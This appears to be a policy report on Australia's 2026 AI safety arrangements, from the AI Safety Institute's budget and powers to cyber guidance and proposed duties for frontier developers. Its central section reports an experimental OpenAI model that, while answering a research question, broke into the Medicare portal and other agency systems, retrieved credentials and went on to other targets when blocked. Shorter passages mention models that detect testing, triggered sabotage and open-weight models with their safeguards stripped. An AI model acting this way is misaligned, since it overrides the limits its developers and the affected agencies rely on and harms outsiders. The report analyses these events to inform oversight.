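CSIRO leads the Institute's other main research project, with support from the Institute and British partners. The researchers are studying how people can oversee and verify the work of capable AI systems at scale.

An AI system can produce more work than people have time to check. A programmer can review a hundred lines of an AI agent's code, but not half a million in a week. Some of the work may also be too specialised for the reviewer. Another AI system could do part of the checking, but somebody would have to establish that it was reliable, and the AI judge in the network's language tests was not.

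Progress on this would help with both horizons, because a welfare agency needs to verify automated decisions and a frontier developer needs to know whether a model is hiding something. In July, Charlton expected results later in 2026. Even a good method would protect Australians from a frontier model only if its developer used the method or let someone else use it.

### How the budget compares

The government's figures for the Institute's funding differ slightly. The department's brief and Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* both give A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Reports of the National AI Plan and the June Senate hearing give A$29.9 million, possibly because of rounding. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives A$29.4 million over four years and does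 not explain the lower figure. All three totals average between A$7.3 million and A$7.5 million a year.

The Institute had A$3.5 million for 2025–26 and spent most of it setting up. That leaves about A$8.8 million for each of the next three years. The permanent annual funding that follows will be around 10% lower, even before inflation, although Ayres told the Senate hearing that the Institute would "get stronger and better over time".

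The table compares this with the foreign budgets that Dudley-Nicholson and Weatherall give, all in Australian dollars. The last column shows each annual budget per person, based on approximate populations.

| Country | Reported funding | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 24 cents |
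| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million | A$1.80 |
| United Kingdom | A$120 million a year | A$120 million | A$1.70 |

Weatherall reports that Britain allocated about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review. Over four years, that would be A$115 million a year, close to the figure in the table. Britain therefore spends about 16 times as much as Australia, which matches Chaney's estimate.

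Australia spends slightly more per resident than Canada, so the Institute's funding is not unusually low for a country without a leading frontier developer. But the annual total matters more, because a test costs about the same whatever the country's population. If each employee costs A$200,000 a year including overheads, the permanent budget would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computing or outside research. They would have to cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, misalignment, interacting agents and chatbots, and advise every regulator.

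Weatherall also notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, the company spends the Institute's average annual budget in less than two and a half hours. Australia therefore cannot expect to check everything the companies do, although the comparison overstates what the Institute needs, since testing a model costs far less than developing one. The Institute could reasonably use its small budget to specialise in a few risks and rely on British methods for the rest, provided that Britain continues to share those methods.

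### Testing without the power to compel

The Institute can ask a company for a model but cannot demand it. If its tests reveal a serious danger, it can warn the developer, the minister and other agencies, but it cannot delay the release or fine anyone. In *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, the journalist Cam Wilson described it as a body inside government with "no real powers" and a modest budget.

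Charlton presented this as a deliberate choice, saying the Institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". The best argument for the separation is that companies may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them. Separation also lets the testers concentrate on science instead of preparing court cases. The government could also set up the Institute quickly, because creating a branch of a department didn't require legislation.

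Britain's experience supports this up to a point. Its institute obtained early access to important models through cooperation and became respected enough for Australia to copy its methods. But British MPs have since decided that cooperation isn't enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access, and of the power to stop a model, among the gaps in Britain's rules. If the lack of these powers is a problem for Britain's institute, which has A$120 million a year and close relationships with the laboratories, it is a bigger problem for Australia's.

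Voluntary cooperation is also least dependable when a test matters most. A company that expects a good result will share its model, but one that is rushing to release a product before a competitor, or has just had an embarrassing failure, has more reason to refuse or delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) published in November 2026, concludes that developers know most about their models' behaviour and emerging risks. It recommends closer technical cooperation and staff exchanges with them, but also recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting.

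A body can have the power to demand information without becoming a regulator. In Australian aviation, the industry Charlton used as a comparison, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents, while a separate regulator licenses and punishes airlines. The Bureau's investigators can require people to answer questions and hand over evidence, and the law limits how courts can use those answers. The Institute could have a similar right to see models and test records, while another body decided on penalties.

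White reports that in November the government announced a separate regulator for frontier companies and plans for outside evaluation of their models. This keeps testing and enforcement apart, but the legislation will determine whether the Institute's own testers get a right of access.

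## Frontier AI misuse and the security agencies

Australia's security agencies were already responding to a frontier model while the Institute was still hiring staff. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company limited its release. Over the next seven months, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the Department of Home Affairs advised government bodies and businesses on defending against attackers with similar tools. This advice dealt with misuse in more practical detail than the National AI Plan had, but it was mostly for the likely victims of an attack and placed no new duties on the companies that build the models.

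### Two warnings in April

Finding a serious software flaw used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so many flaws went unnoticed for years. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said in a notice on 9 April that each new generation of models was reducing the cost and skill required. Because the flaws already exist, software companies can also use the models to find and fix them before an attacker does. According to Reuters' *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos had found "thousands" of major flaws, and Burke's spokesperson said the government was working with Anthropic and other software providers on the problem.

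On 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described independent tests of Mythos by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos was the first model to link individual hacking tasks into a complete intrusion on its own, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. On some runs it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders or alarms, but it often got stuck in more complex networks with barriers between their parts. ASD took this as a sign that ordinary defences still worked. However, the model kept improving as the testers gave it more computing power, and they found no point at which the improvement stopped.

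ASD also reported that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's flaw-finding techniques with cheap open-weight models, so it was no longer safe to assume that hostile groups would remain many months behind the frontier. This limits the protection Anthropic's restricted release could offer, since attackers without access to Mythos could download a model with some of the same capabilities.

The gap looked even smaller in a later update, in which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) found that mid-range models in a good harness could match the results of the best models. A harness is the software that coordinates AI models, gives them tools and checks their output. Microsoft's harness, for example, runs more than 100 specialised agents that look for flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. This helps both defenders and criminals with modest budgets.

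### Why the basics come first

Home Affairs gave federal agencies their main instructions in Policy Advisory 001-2026, which GovTechReview's *Getting the basics right* (2026) covered on 1 June. The department's summary, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), warns of a "vulnerability storm" as AI makes known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes the advisory as saying that agencies could defend themselves without "the most advanced frontier AI models".

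The reasoning depends on timing. Suppose a company publishes a fix for a flaw in its hospital booking software, and attackers study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. If this takes them five days, a hospital that installs fixes within two days is safe, while one that updates monthly could be exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to five hours, even the faster hospital is exposed for about 43 hours.

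Patching sooner shortens that period but can't eliminate it. The hospital can also take the booking system off the internet, or separate it from patient records so an intruder can't get any further. In its April notice, ASD therefore told organisations to reduce their exposure and to "patch everyday". It suggested installing every fix, including those for minor flaws, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

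There are also more fixes to install. ASD reported that a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser repaired 271 flaws found by Mythos, and that Microsoft's June 2026 update contained 206 fixes, its largest monthly batch on record.

The most advanced models would help agencies with only part of this work. Agencies mostly run software written by outside companies, and those companies have the most use for a model that finds flaws in code. Agencies have to install the fixes, which requires staff and a willingness to interrupt services. According to iTnews, Home Affairs advised agencies to adopt AI for cyber defence in the medium term, once the basics were in place, because a poorly installed AI tool could create new risks.

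Most agencies had not fully implemented basic cyber protections. The government measures them against the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) Essential Eight, which includes patching, backups and multi-factor authentication. ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* reports that only 22% of agencies reached the second maturity level in 2025. That was up from 15% in 2024 but below the 25% of 2023, partly because ASD had made the level harder to reach. Home Affairs had identified the right weakness, but it was asking for quick improvements that most agencies had not managed in years.

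Another reason to plan for doing without the best models was that Australia might not get access to them. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* warned that governments might guard frontier models as national assets. Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms* reported that ASD did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether it had sought access to Mythos. OpenAI, however, agreed to give verified Australian defenders advanced tools for security work.

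Other organisations repeated the advice. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre adapted the advisory for its own country in *Cyber Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors and ASD jointly published guidance for boards in August. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies' leaders predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months, and told organisations to replace unsupported systems and assume that breaches would occur. Four days earlier, an OpenAI model had got into the Medicare statistics portal, but the Australian government did not yet know about it.

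The government moved faster once it knew. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the government would speed up the retirement of vulnerable systems. Home Affairs ordered a government-wide stocktake of old technology within six months, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*. It had issued a similar direction in July 2024, which required agencies to identify vulnerable technology and manage the risks, according to the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Protective security directions under PSPF*.

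### Guidance for people who test AI agents

On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that test AI agents' hacking abilities or prepare agents for cyber defence. These tests can be hazardous because testers may give an agent passwords and network access, or switch off its safeguards to see everything it can do. ASD advised the organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, limit its permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautioned against relying only on written instructions to the agent or on the model's built-in safeguards.

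This advice is the closest the agencies' published cyber guidance came to addressing loss of control. It treats the agent itself as a possible source of unauthorised activity, whereas the April notices were about people using AI to attack. It would suit a frontier developer as well as a bank's security team, but it is voluntary and covers only testing. ASD has separate guidance for agents in everyday use.

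### What cyber and infrastructure law covers

The Parliament of Australia's *Committee comments and recommendations*, from a review of the bill, describes the four main measures in the Cyber Security Act 2024. Makers of internet-connected devices must meet security standards. Businesses above a certain size must report ransomware payments. An independent board can review serious cyber incidents afterwards. The Act also limits how the government can use information that companies volunteer about an incident.

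All four measures could matter in an attack that used a frontier model. If a criminal used a chatbot to write ransomware and a Perth manufacturer paid the ransom, the manufacturer would have to report the payment, and the board might later study the attack if it were serious enough. But none of them requires the chatbot's developer to check whether its model can write ransomware. Parliament's committee wanted the reporting duty to apply only to incidents related to a business's Australian operations, after business and legal groups worried that it would reach further.

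The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 places heavier duties on the owners and operators of essential services such as electricity, water and telecommunications. The Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* (2026) explains that they must identify and manage cyber risks that could disrupt those services. This duty is the same whether the attacker is a person, a person using an AI tool or an AI agent acting on its own. It applies to a power company, for example, but not to the developer of a model used to attack that company.

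The government published the second stage of its cyber security strategy, covering 2026 to 2028, on 11 June. It provided an additional A$89.3 million over four years, about three times the Institute's budget for a similar period, according to the Minister for Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026). The money also has to cover small-business security, drones, subsea cables and household routers.

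In its *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026), the Department of Home Affairs planned to lead a Five Eyes ministerial working group on AI and to study AI threats with ASD, Defence, the intelligence agencies and others. It also planned to check whether the government's crisis arrangements would work in a major AI incident. It noted that a single catastrophic cyber incident could cost the economy A$35 billion, well above the A$20 billion threshold for a catastrophe in Good Ancestors' expert survey.

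### What Good Ancestors wanted from the strategy

In its August 2025 submission on the second stage, Good Ancestors complained that the first stage had taken a "watch and wait" approach to AI and that the consultation paper for the second made only minimal, generic mentions of it. Good Ancestors wanted the government to prepare for the five threats in its expert survey, which included open-weight misuse, dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

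Good Ancestors, a charity, cited a July 2025 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from open-weight models. The original models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with about 95%. The charity concluded that open-weight models needed stronger safeguards than closed ones. It also cited Google's assessment that one of Google's models had reached an early warning threshold for helping people cause mass casualties. On loss of control, it noted that Australia had endorsed the Hiroshima Process international code of conduct, under which developers should manage the risk of models copying themselves. Australia had not put the code into law.

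The table compares the submission's main requests with the government's response by June 2026.

| Request | Government's response |
|---|---|
| An AI safety institute | Met. Ministers announced it in November 2025. |
| An AI act requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and assess each model's dangerous abilities | Not in the action plan |
| Higher safety standards for open-weight models | Not in the action plan, which does not mention open-weight models |
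| A crisis plan for AI incidents, including loss of control | Partly met. Home Affairs will assess whether existing crisis arrangements are suitable. |
| Infrastructure law to cover all data centres that train or run AI models | Not adopted. Home Affairs will explore other changes to the law, and the Institute will set out what the government expects of data centres. |
| Compulsory reporting of AI incidents by suppliers | Partly met. Home Affairs will encourage more information sharing about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. |
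| Special checks on AI products that agencies buy | Partly met. The government will strengthen its buying rules for technology in general. |

The government gave AI more attention than the charity had feared, and acknowledged that criminals were using it to "supercharge" their abilities. That acknowledgement covers the cyber part of dangerous capabilities, but the action plan leaves out loss of control and open-weight misuse. A cyber strategy may not be the natural place for a policy on AI systems escaping human direction. Leaving out open-weight misuse is harder to defend, because open-weight hacking tools are plainly a cyber security problem and ASD had warned about them six weeks before the plan came out.

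In its summary, the department also promised to stay ahead of future AI threats "through the Australian AI Safety Institute", but the only task it assigned to the Institute by name was the work on data centres. Including AI data centres in infrastructure law would have been a modest gain, because most frontier training happens overseas.

In February 2025, Home Affairs ordered agencies to remove all products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government systems. Good Ancestors thought the public reasons for the ban reflected ordinary concerns about foreign technology suppliers and missed risks specific to AI, such as a model that behaves well in tests but has been trained to sabotage code when it detects a certain trigger. The ban protects government data but does not prevent misuse, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and criminals can still download them.

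### Biological and chemical weapons

Australia bans biological and chemical weapons, regulates laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and requires permits to export listed pathogens, toxins and chemical ingredients. These laws apply whether or not somebody used AI. But export controls restrict what leaves the country, so they don't cover a user in Melbourne who asks an American chatbot about a toxin.

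The main public measure specific to AI is Home Affairs' group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. Neither the safety chapter of the National AI Plan nor the cyber action plan contains any rules arising from the group's work. Neither requires DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which Good Ancestors proposed in 2024, or developers to test whether their models can help make a weapon. The item closest to biology in the cyber plan is a pilot on protecting human genomic and clinical trial data.

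The agencies' unpublished work may go further. The Department of Home Affairs listed the health and agriculture departments among the contributors to its study of AI threats, and both would have a role in responding to an engineered disease. But Home Affairs did not mention disease or weapons when it described the study.

### Protecting targets and restraining the source

Nearly all of the 2026 security guidance is about protecting potential targets. This has a large practical advantage, because a hospital can install a fix without knowing who might attack it or which model they would use, and without a foreign developer's cooperation. The fix works equally well against attacks that use an open-weight model. But thousands of organisations have to do the work separately, and most federal agencies had not reached the government's own standard.

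The approach is much less suited to biological weapons. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best. Pandemic planning reduces the damage from an outbreak, however it starts, but it is a poor substitute for making the virus harder to create by screening DNA orders or stopping AI models from giving crucial help.

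Restricting one company's model may delay misuse only briefly, since ASD found that cheap open-weight models could reproduce much of Mythos's work. It can also hurt defenders. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to the University of Surrey. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models. The US could impose this restriction because Anthropic is an American company, and Australian organisations that wanted to use the models for defence, such as hospitals, had no say in the decision.

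## The 2026 Medicare portal incident and the rapid review

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model looking for figures on medicine spending broke into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government system. Security agencies were then advising organisations on attackers who use AI, but no human attacker was behind this incident. OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government then ordered a rapid review of its laws, procedures and defences, and accepted all 18 recommendations.

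### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains its models partly on research questions that users might ask, which the models are supposed to answer from published statistics. In this case, the question was how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities across Victoria, according to the company's account quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

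The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from government emails and text messages, puts this at around 4am to 5am on 19 June, Canberra time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which explains the date Albanese gave.

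The model got past the portal's access restrictions, ran commands on the server, read internal files and source code, and wrote files. According to OpenAI, the model was still trying to answer the original question. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the break-in as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

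OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, and Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of the government's network. In its first message to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but by the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The change is serious because stolen credentials can let an intruder back in after the agency has closed the original security hole.

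OpenAI's models had also accessed three other agencies' systems. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the date the company notified each agency.

| Agency | What OpenAI says its models did | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files | 10 September |
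| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results | 10 September |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved system settings, logs and website data through a public crime map | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Failed to get past access controls, but downloaded statistics that seem to have been public | 24 September |

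By 10 October, after its apology, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### Ninety-seven days from break-in to disclosure

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet documented the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI investigates without telling Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
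| OpenAI's email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | 36 hours |
| Services Australia checks the report | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |
| Albanese tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. It missed the break-in at first and found it only because its agents also breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. After that breach, OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August.

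OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before telling the government. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that the company said it wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early warning would have been useful even without the details, because Services Australia found in September that the security flaw in its portal was still there. Any criminal who discovered the flaw during OpenAI's investigation could have used it.

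OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia provides for cyber security tip-offs from the public. This is a normal channel for a researcher who has noticed a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already exploited one. Staff found the email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, during their daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of ASD, the same day.

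In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective". Even so, finding, checking and confirming an unexpected report over a weekend accounted for only four or five days of the government's response, and the slower part came afterwards. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to major incidents, did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Neither did the AI Safety Institute, which the government had created to understand this kind of behaviour.

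Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that he had also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his disappointment at the late notice. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

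### No clear duty to report

Australian law did not clearly require OpenAI to act faster. Under the data breach scheme, which the privacy regulator (OAIC) describes in its *Statement on MediSecure data breach*, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable if a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. If the model took no personal information, that duty did not arise. The Cyber Security Act's reporting duty did not arise either, because nobody had demanded a ransom. Critical infrastructure law would not have applied to OpenAI as the developer of the intruding model.

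These rules mostly assume that the victim finds out first. The law firm Sparke Helmore makes the same assumption in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, which advises organisations to notify an AI provider immediately if they suspect it of compromising their systems. But Services Australia suspected nothing until the provider wrote to it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised for both the break-ins and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). Jason Kwon repeated the apology to the joint committee on 6 October. At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its own records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

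OpenAI said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments involved. Models there now work from stored copies of web pages, so they cannot send commands to a real agency's server. The company also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. Blocking access is more reassuring than monitoring because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing bad behaviour in time. But it protects outsiders only where OpenAI applies it, and useful AI agents eventually have to work on the live internet.

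OpenAI promised to set up a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, who would propose better reporting rules and ways to secure government systems before the end of 2026. It also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a US$1 billion cyber defence fund. The experts may well produce good proposals, but the government would be unwise to rely on a body set up by the company that caused the incident.

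### Loss of control or a containment failure

The incident counts as misalignment rather than misuse, because OpenAI had asked an innocent question, nobody told the model to break in, and the model used a method that OpenAI had not intended. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, released on 24 September, likewise describe "mis-aligned activity" that led to a cyber incident. It is harder to decide whether this was also an early case of loss of control.

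The case for calling it one begins with the model's persistence. When one agency's controls stopped the model, it went to another agency and got in. OpenAI's agents also breached Hugging Face and tried unsuccessfully to get into the US Department of Education's website, so the behaviour was not confined to one run or one website. Most importantly, nobody intervened. OpenAI presumably could have stopped the model at any moment, but its staff didn't know there was anything to stop.

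The other view is that OpenAI ran a risky test in a badly secured environment. It gave a model without full safeguards access to the live internet, and the model found a hole in a government portal that a human hacker could also have found. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that this was a traditional security lesson in a new context. He argued that developers need strong isolation and independent enforcement, and should not rely on an AI agent to contain itself. OpenAI's main remedy, cutting off live internet access, supports his view because it is ordinary security engineering and needs no advance in alignment research.

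The containment view fits the known facts better. OpenAI did not report that the model had resisted being shut down, copied itself or tried to hide, and the company's first review found no sign that the model had kept a way back into the portal. "Loss of control" is a more useful term for a system that people would struggle to stop even after noticing the problem. But containment is one of the main protections against such a system, and in this case it failed when a model was only looking up a statistic. A more capable model that behaved the same way would need much stronger containment.

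The classification also affected what officials did. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's cyber team treated it as one, checking and fixing the flaw. That was the right first step, but PM&C found that officials across government did not consider the incident's wider implications early on because it was unclear whether it was a new kind of incident.

### The rapid review

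PM&C led the review, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the Institute and Services Australia, so several of these bodies were helping to judge their own performance. PM&C still criticised both the government and OpenAI. It found that OpenAI engaged constructively after the first contact, but that the timing and method of its initial disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but unsuited to identifying an incident like this one.

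The government released the recommendations on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government did not release the findings that day, though the full review is now public. Albanese and three other ministers said work on the recommendations had begun. However, some of the most important recommendations only require officials to consider a change, so the government can accept and carry them out without changing the law.

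| Recommendation | What the government has agreed to do | What it has not yet decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange more information with frontier developers | Strengthen the arrangements and engage with OpenAI's taskforce | Whether to exchange staff with the developers |
| 2. Attract developers' research, training and safety work | Continue to encourage it | What to ask for in return |
| 3. Mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting | Consider it | Whether to require it, and how quickly companies would have to report |
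| 4. Timely reporting of incidents and near misses | Explore options | What legal protection to give companies that report |
| 8. Criminal law reform | Have the Attorney-General's Department consider options with the police, Home Affairs and others | Whether to create any new offence |

The reporting proposals contain no rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. On the same day, the government went further than the review by announcing six duties for frontier companies, including rapid incident notification, but it does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

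The second recommendation aims to bring frontier companies to Australia, which PM&C expects would give the government more leverage over them. Local staff and computers would be easier for a court or regulator to reach than OpenAI's were in June. But a government that has worked hard to attract a company's investment may be slower to punish it.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

The third recommendation covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents, so a company might have to report that a model had deceived its testers even if nobody was harmed. The recommendation is much broader than data breach law and would give officials some of the information about loss of control that they now get only when companies choose to publish it.

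A reporting deadline would have only partly helped with the June break-in. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the date by which it had documented the break-in, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The first 54 days would still have passed without a report, because OpenAI could not report a break-in it hadn't noticed. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

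Parliament or a regulator would also have to decide which events companies must report. OpenAI said the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its own test for disclosure, because it seemed consistent with public access, but it also said its agents had tried to get past the institute's access controls. A government might reasonably want to know about the attempt, whatever the outcome. But with billions of runs to search, a company required to report every odd action could overwhelm officials with trivial cases.

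The fourth recommendation is to reduce the fear of being punished for disclosure through protections similar to the "limited use" rules that already cover information volunteered about cyber incidents. For example, a developer might discover that a model had found a way out of its test environment but had not used it. If the disclosure were protected, the company's lawyers would have less reason to advise silence, and officials could warn other developers. The protection would have to be narrow enough that a company could not escape a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it first.

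### A "failure to prevent" offence

Australia's computer offences are hard to apply when nobody intended what a model did, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. The eighth recommendation sets out two ways to fill this gap, and the government could combine them. The first is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulation, which would require that regulation to exist first.

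The second is a separate offence for a company that develops an AI model that causes harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody wanted or knew about the harm. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A similar offence has applied since 2024 to companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials, and those companies can defend themselves by showing that they had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

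Most cases would depend on what counted as reasonable. OpenAI could have argued in June that it did not expect a research task to end in a break-in, although models had already got around restrictions in laboratory experiments. A company that gave a similar model the same freedom after the Hugging Face breach would have a much weaker excuse. Prosecutors would also have to show harm, and Albanese called the Medicare incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. He did not directly answer when asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws.

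Toby Walsh wanted to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. His point about fines is persuasive for a company that spends billions on research every year. But the fourth recommendation is meant to encourage companies to report incidents early, and personal liability could make executives less willing to do so.

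### Defences and crisis plans

PM&C agreed with the security agencies that basic cyber protections remain essential, but it also wanted the government to use AI more for defence. It recommended retiring old technology, keeping systems off the public internet where possible and moving data into secure central environments. Home Affairs had already ordered agencies to complete its stocktake of old systems within six months, so they should finish around the end of March 2027.

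Keeping systems offline is of limited use for a service that exists to publish statistics. PM&C also advised agencies to consider how autonomous AI might change which systems are attacked, and the Medicare portal is a good example. A thief looking for money or identities would have had little use for figures on skin medicines, but the model had been told to find them. Agencies that rank systems by their value to criminals could leave similar ones poorly protected.

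For crisis planning, PM&C wanted technical agencies to share information sooner with the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the rest of government. The Institute could help officials judge whether a model's behaviour is new if they ask early and it has staff available, which is not guaranteed on its small budget. The staff exchanges PM&C suggested are a milder version of the joint committee's October proposal to place independent experts inside frontier companies.

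The government's crisis framework assigns responsibilities by type of hazard. PM&C concluded that AI would change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyber attacks, so the agencies in charge should reassess their plans. The health department, for instance, could ask whether AI makes an engineered outbreak more likely. Responsibility would be harder to assign if an AI agent disrupted hospitals, banks and power stations at once, because officials would first have to recognise that the failures had a common cause.

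## The proposed duties for frontier AI companies and their regulator

On 10 November 2026, Albanese released the recommendations of the rapid review of the Medicare portal incident and announced *New Australian AI safety and security protections*, a plan for six legal duties on frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. The plan went further than the review, which mostly asked officials to consider new rules. The duties would be Australia's first binding rules written specifically for developers of the most capable models. The government has not yet introduced a bill. It promised further work and consultation before giving more details, according to EconoTimes.

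### The six duties

*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model. This could mean both protecting the weights from theft by outsiders and restricting which systems the model can reach. Protecting the weights mainly reduces misuse, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Restricting the model's access, for instance by training it on stored web pages instead of the live internet, reduces the risk of loss of control.

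Including development is important because the OpenAI prototype was still in training when it broke into the portal. According to Xinhua, Kwon told the joint committee in October that OpenAI had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. A law could require every frontier company to do the same. The government has not set a standard for these controls, but the Australian Signals Directorate's November guidance on testing AI agents would be a reasonable starting point.

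A company would also have to flag and reduce serious risks from its models. If its testers found that a new model could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a toxin, the company might train the model to refuse such requests, check who its customers are, or hold the model back. This duty is the broadest of the six, since serious risks could include both misuse and loss of control. It is also the vaguest, because the government has not defined "serious risk" or decided how much risk may remain after a company has added safeguards.

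Ministers at Seoul in 2024 planned to work out thresholds for severe risk, but never did. Eight days after Albanese's announcement, Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's regulation, the first of which was defining the harms and the acceptable risks. Until somebody sets a threshold, each company will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and a regulator will struggle to prove it wrong.

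The third duty is to allow independent evaluation. Its usefulness depends on the access and records the company provides. A tester with an ordinary customer account may see the model refuse a question about weapons, which shows only that the safeguard worked on that question. If testers can switch the safeguards off, they learn what information the model can provide, and therefore what a criminal could get by defeating them. The company's own test records would also help, because they might show that the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

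The government has not decided who would choose and pay the evaluator, whether the evaluation must come before release, or what happens after a bad result. An evaluator who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient, as a financial auditor does. Permission to evaluate is also of little use without the staff and computers to do it, and the Institute's budget is small.

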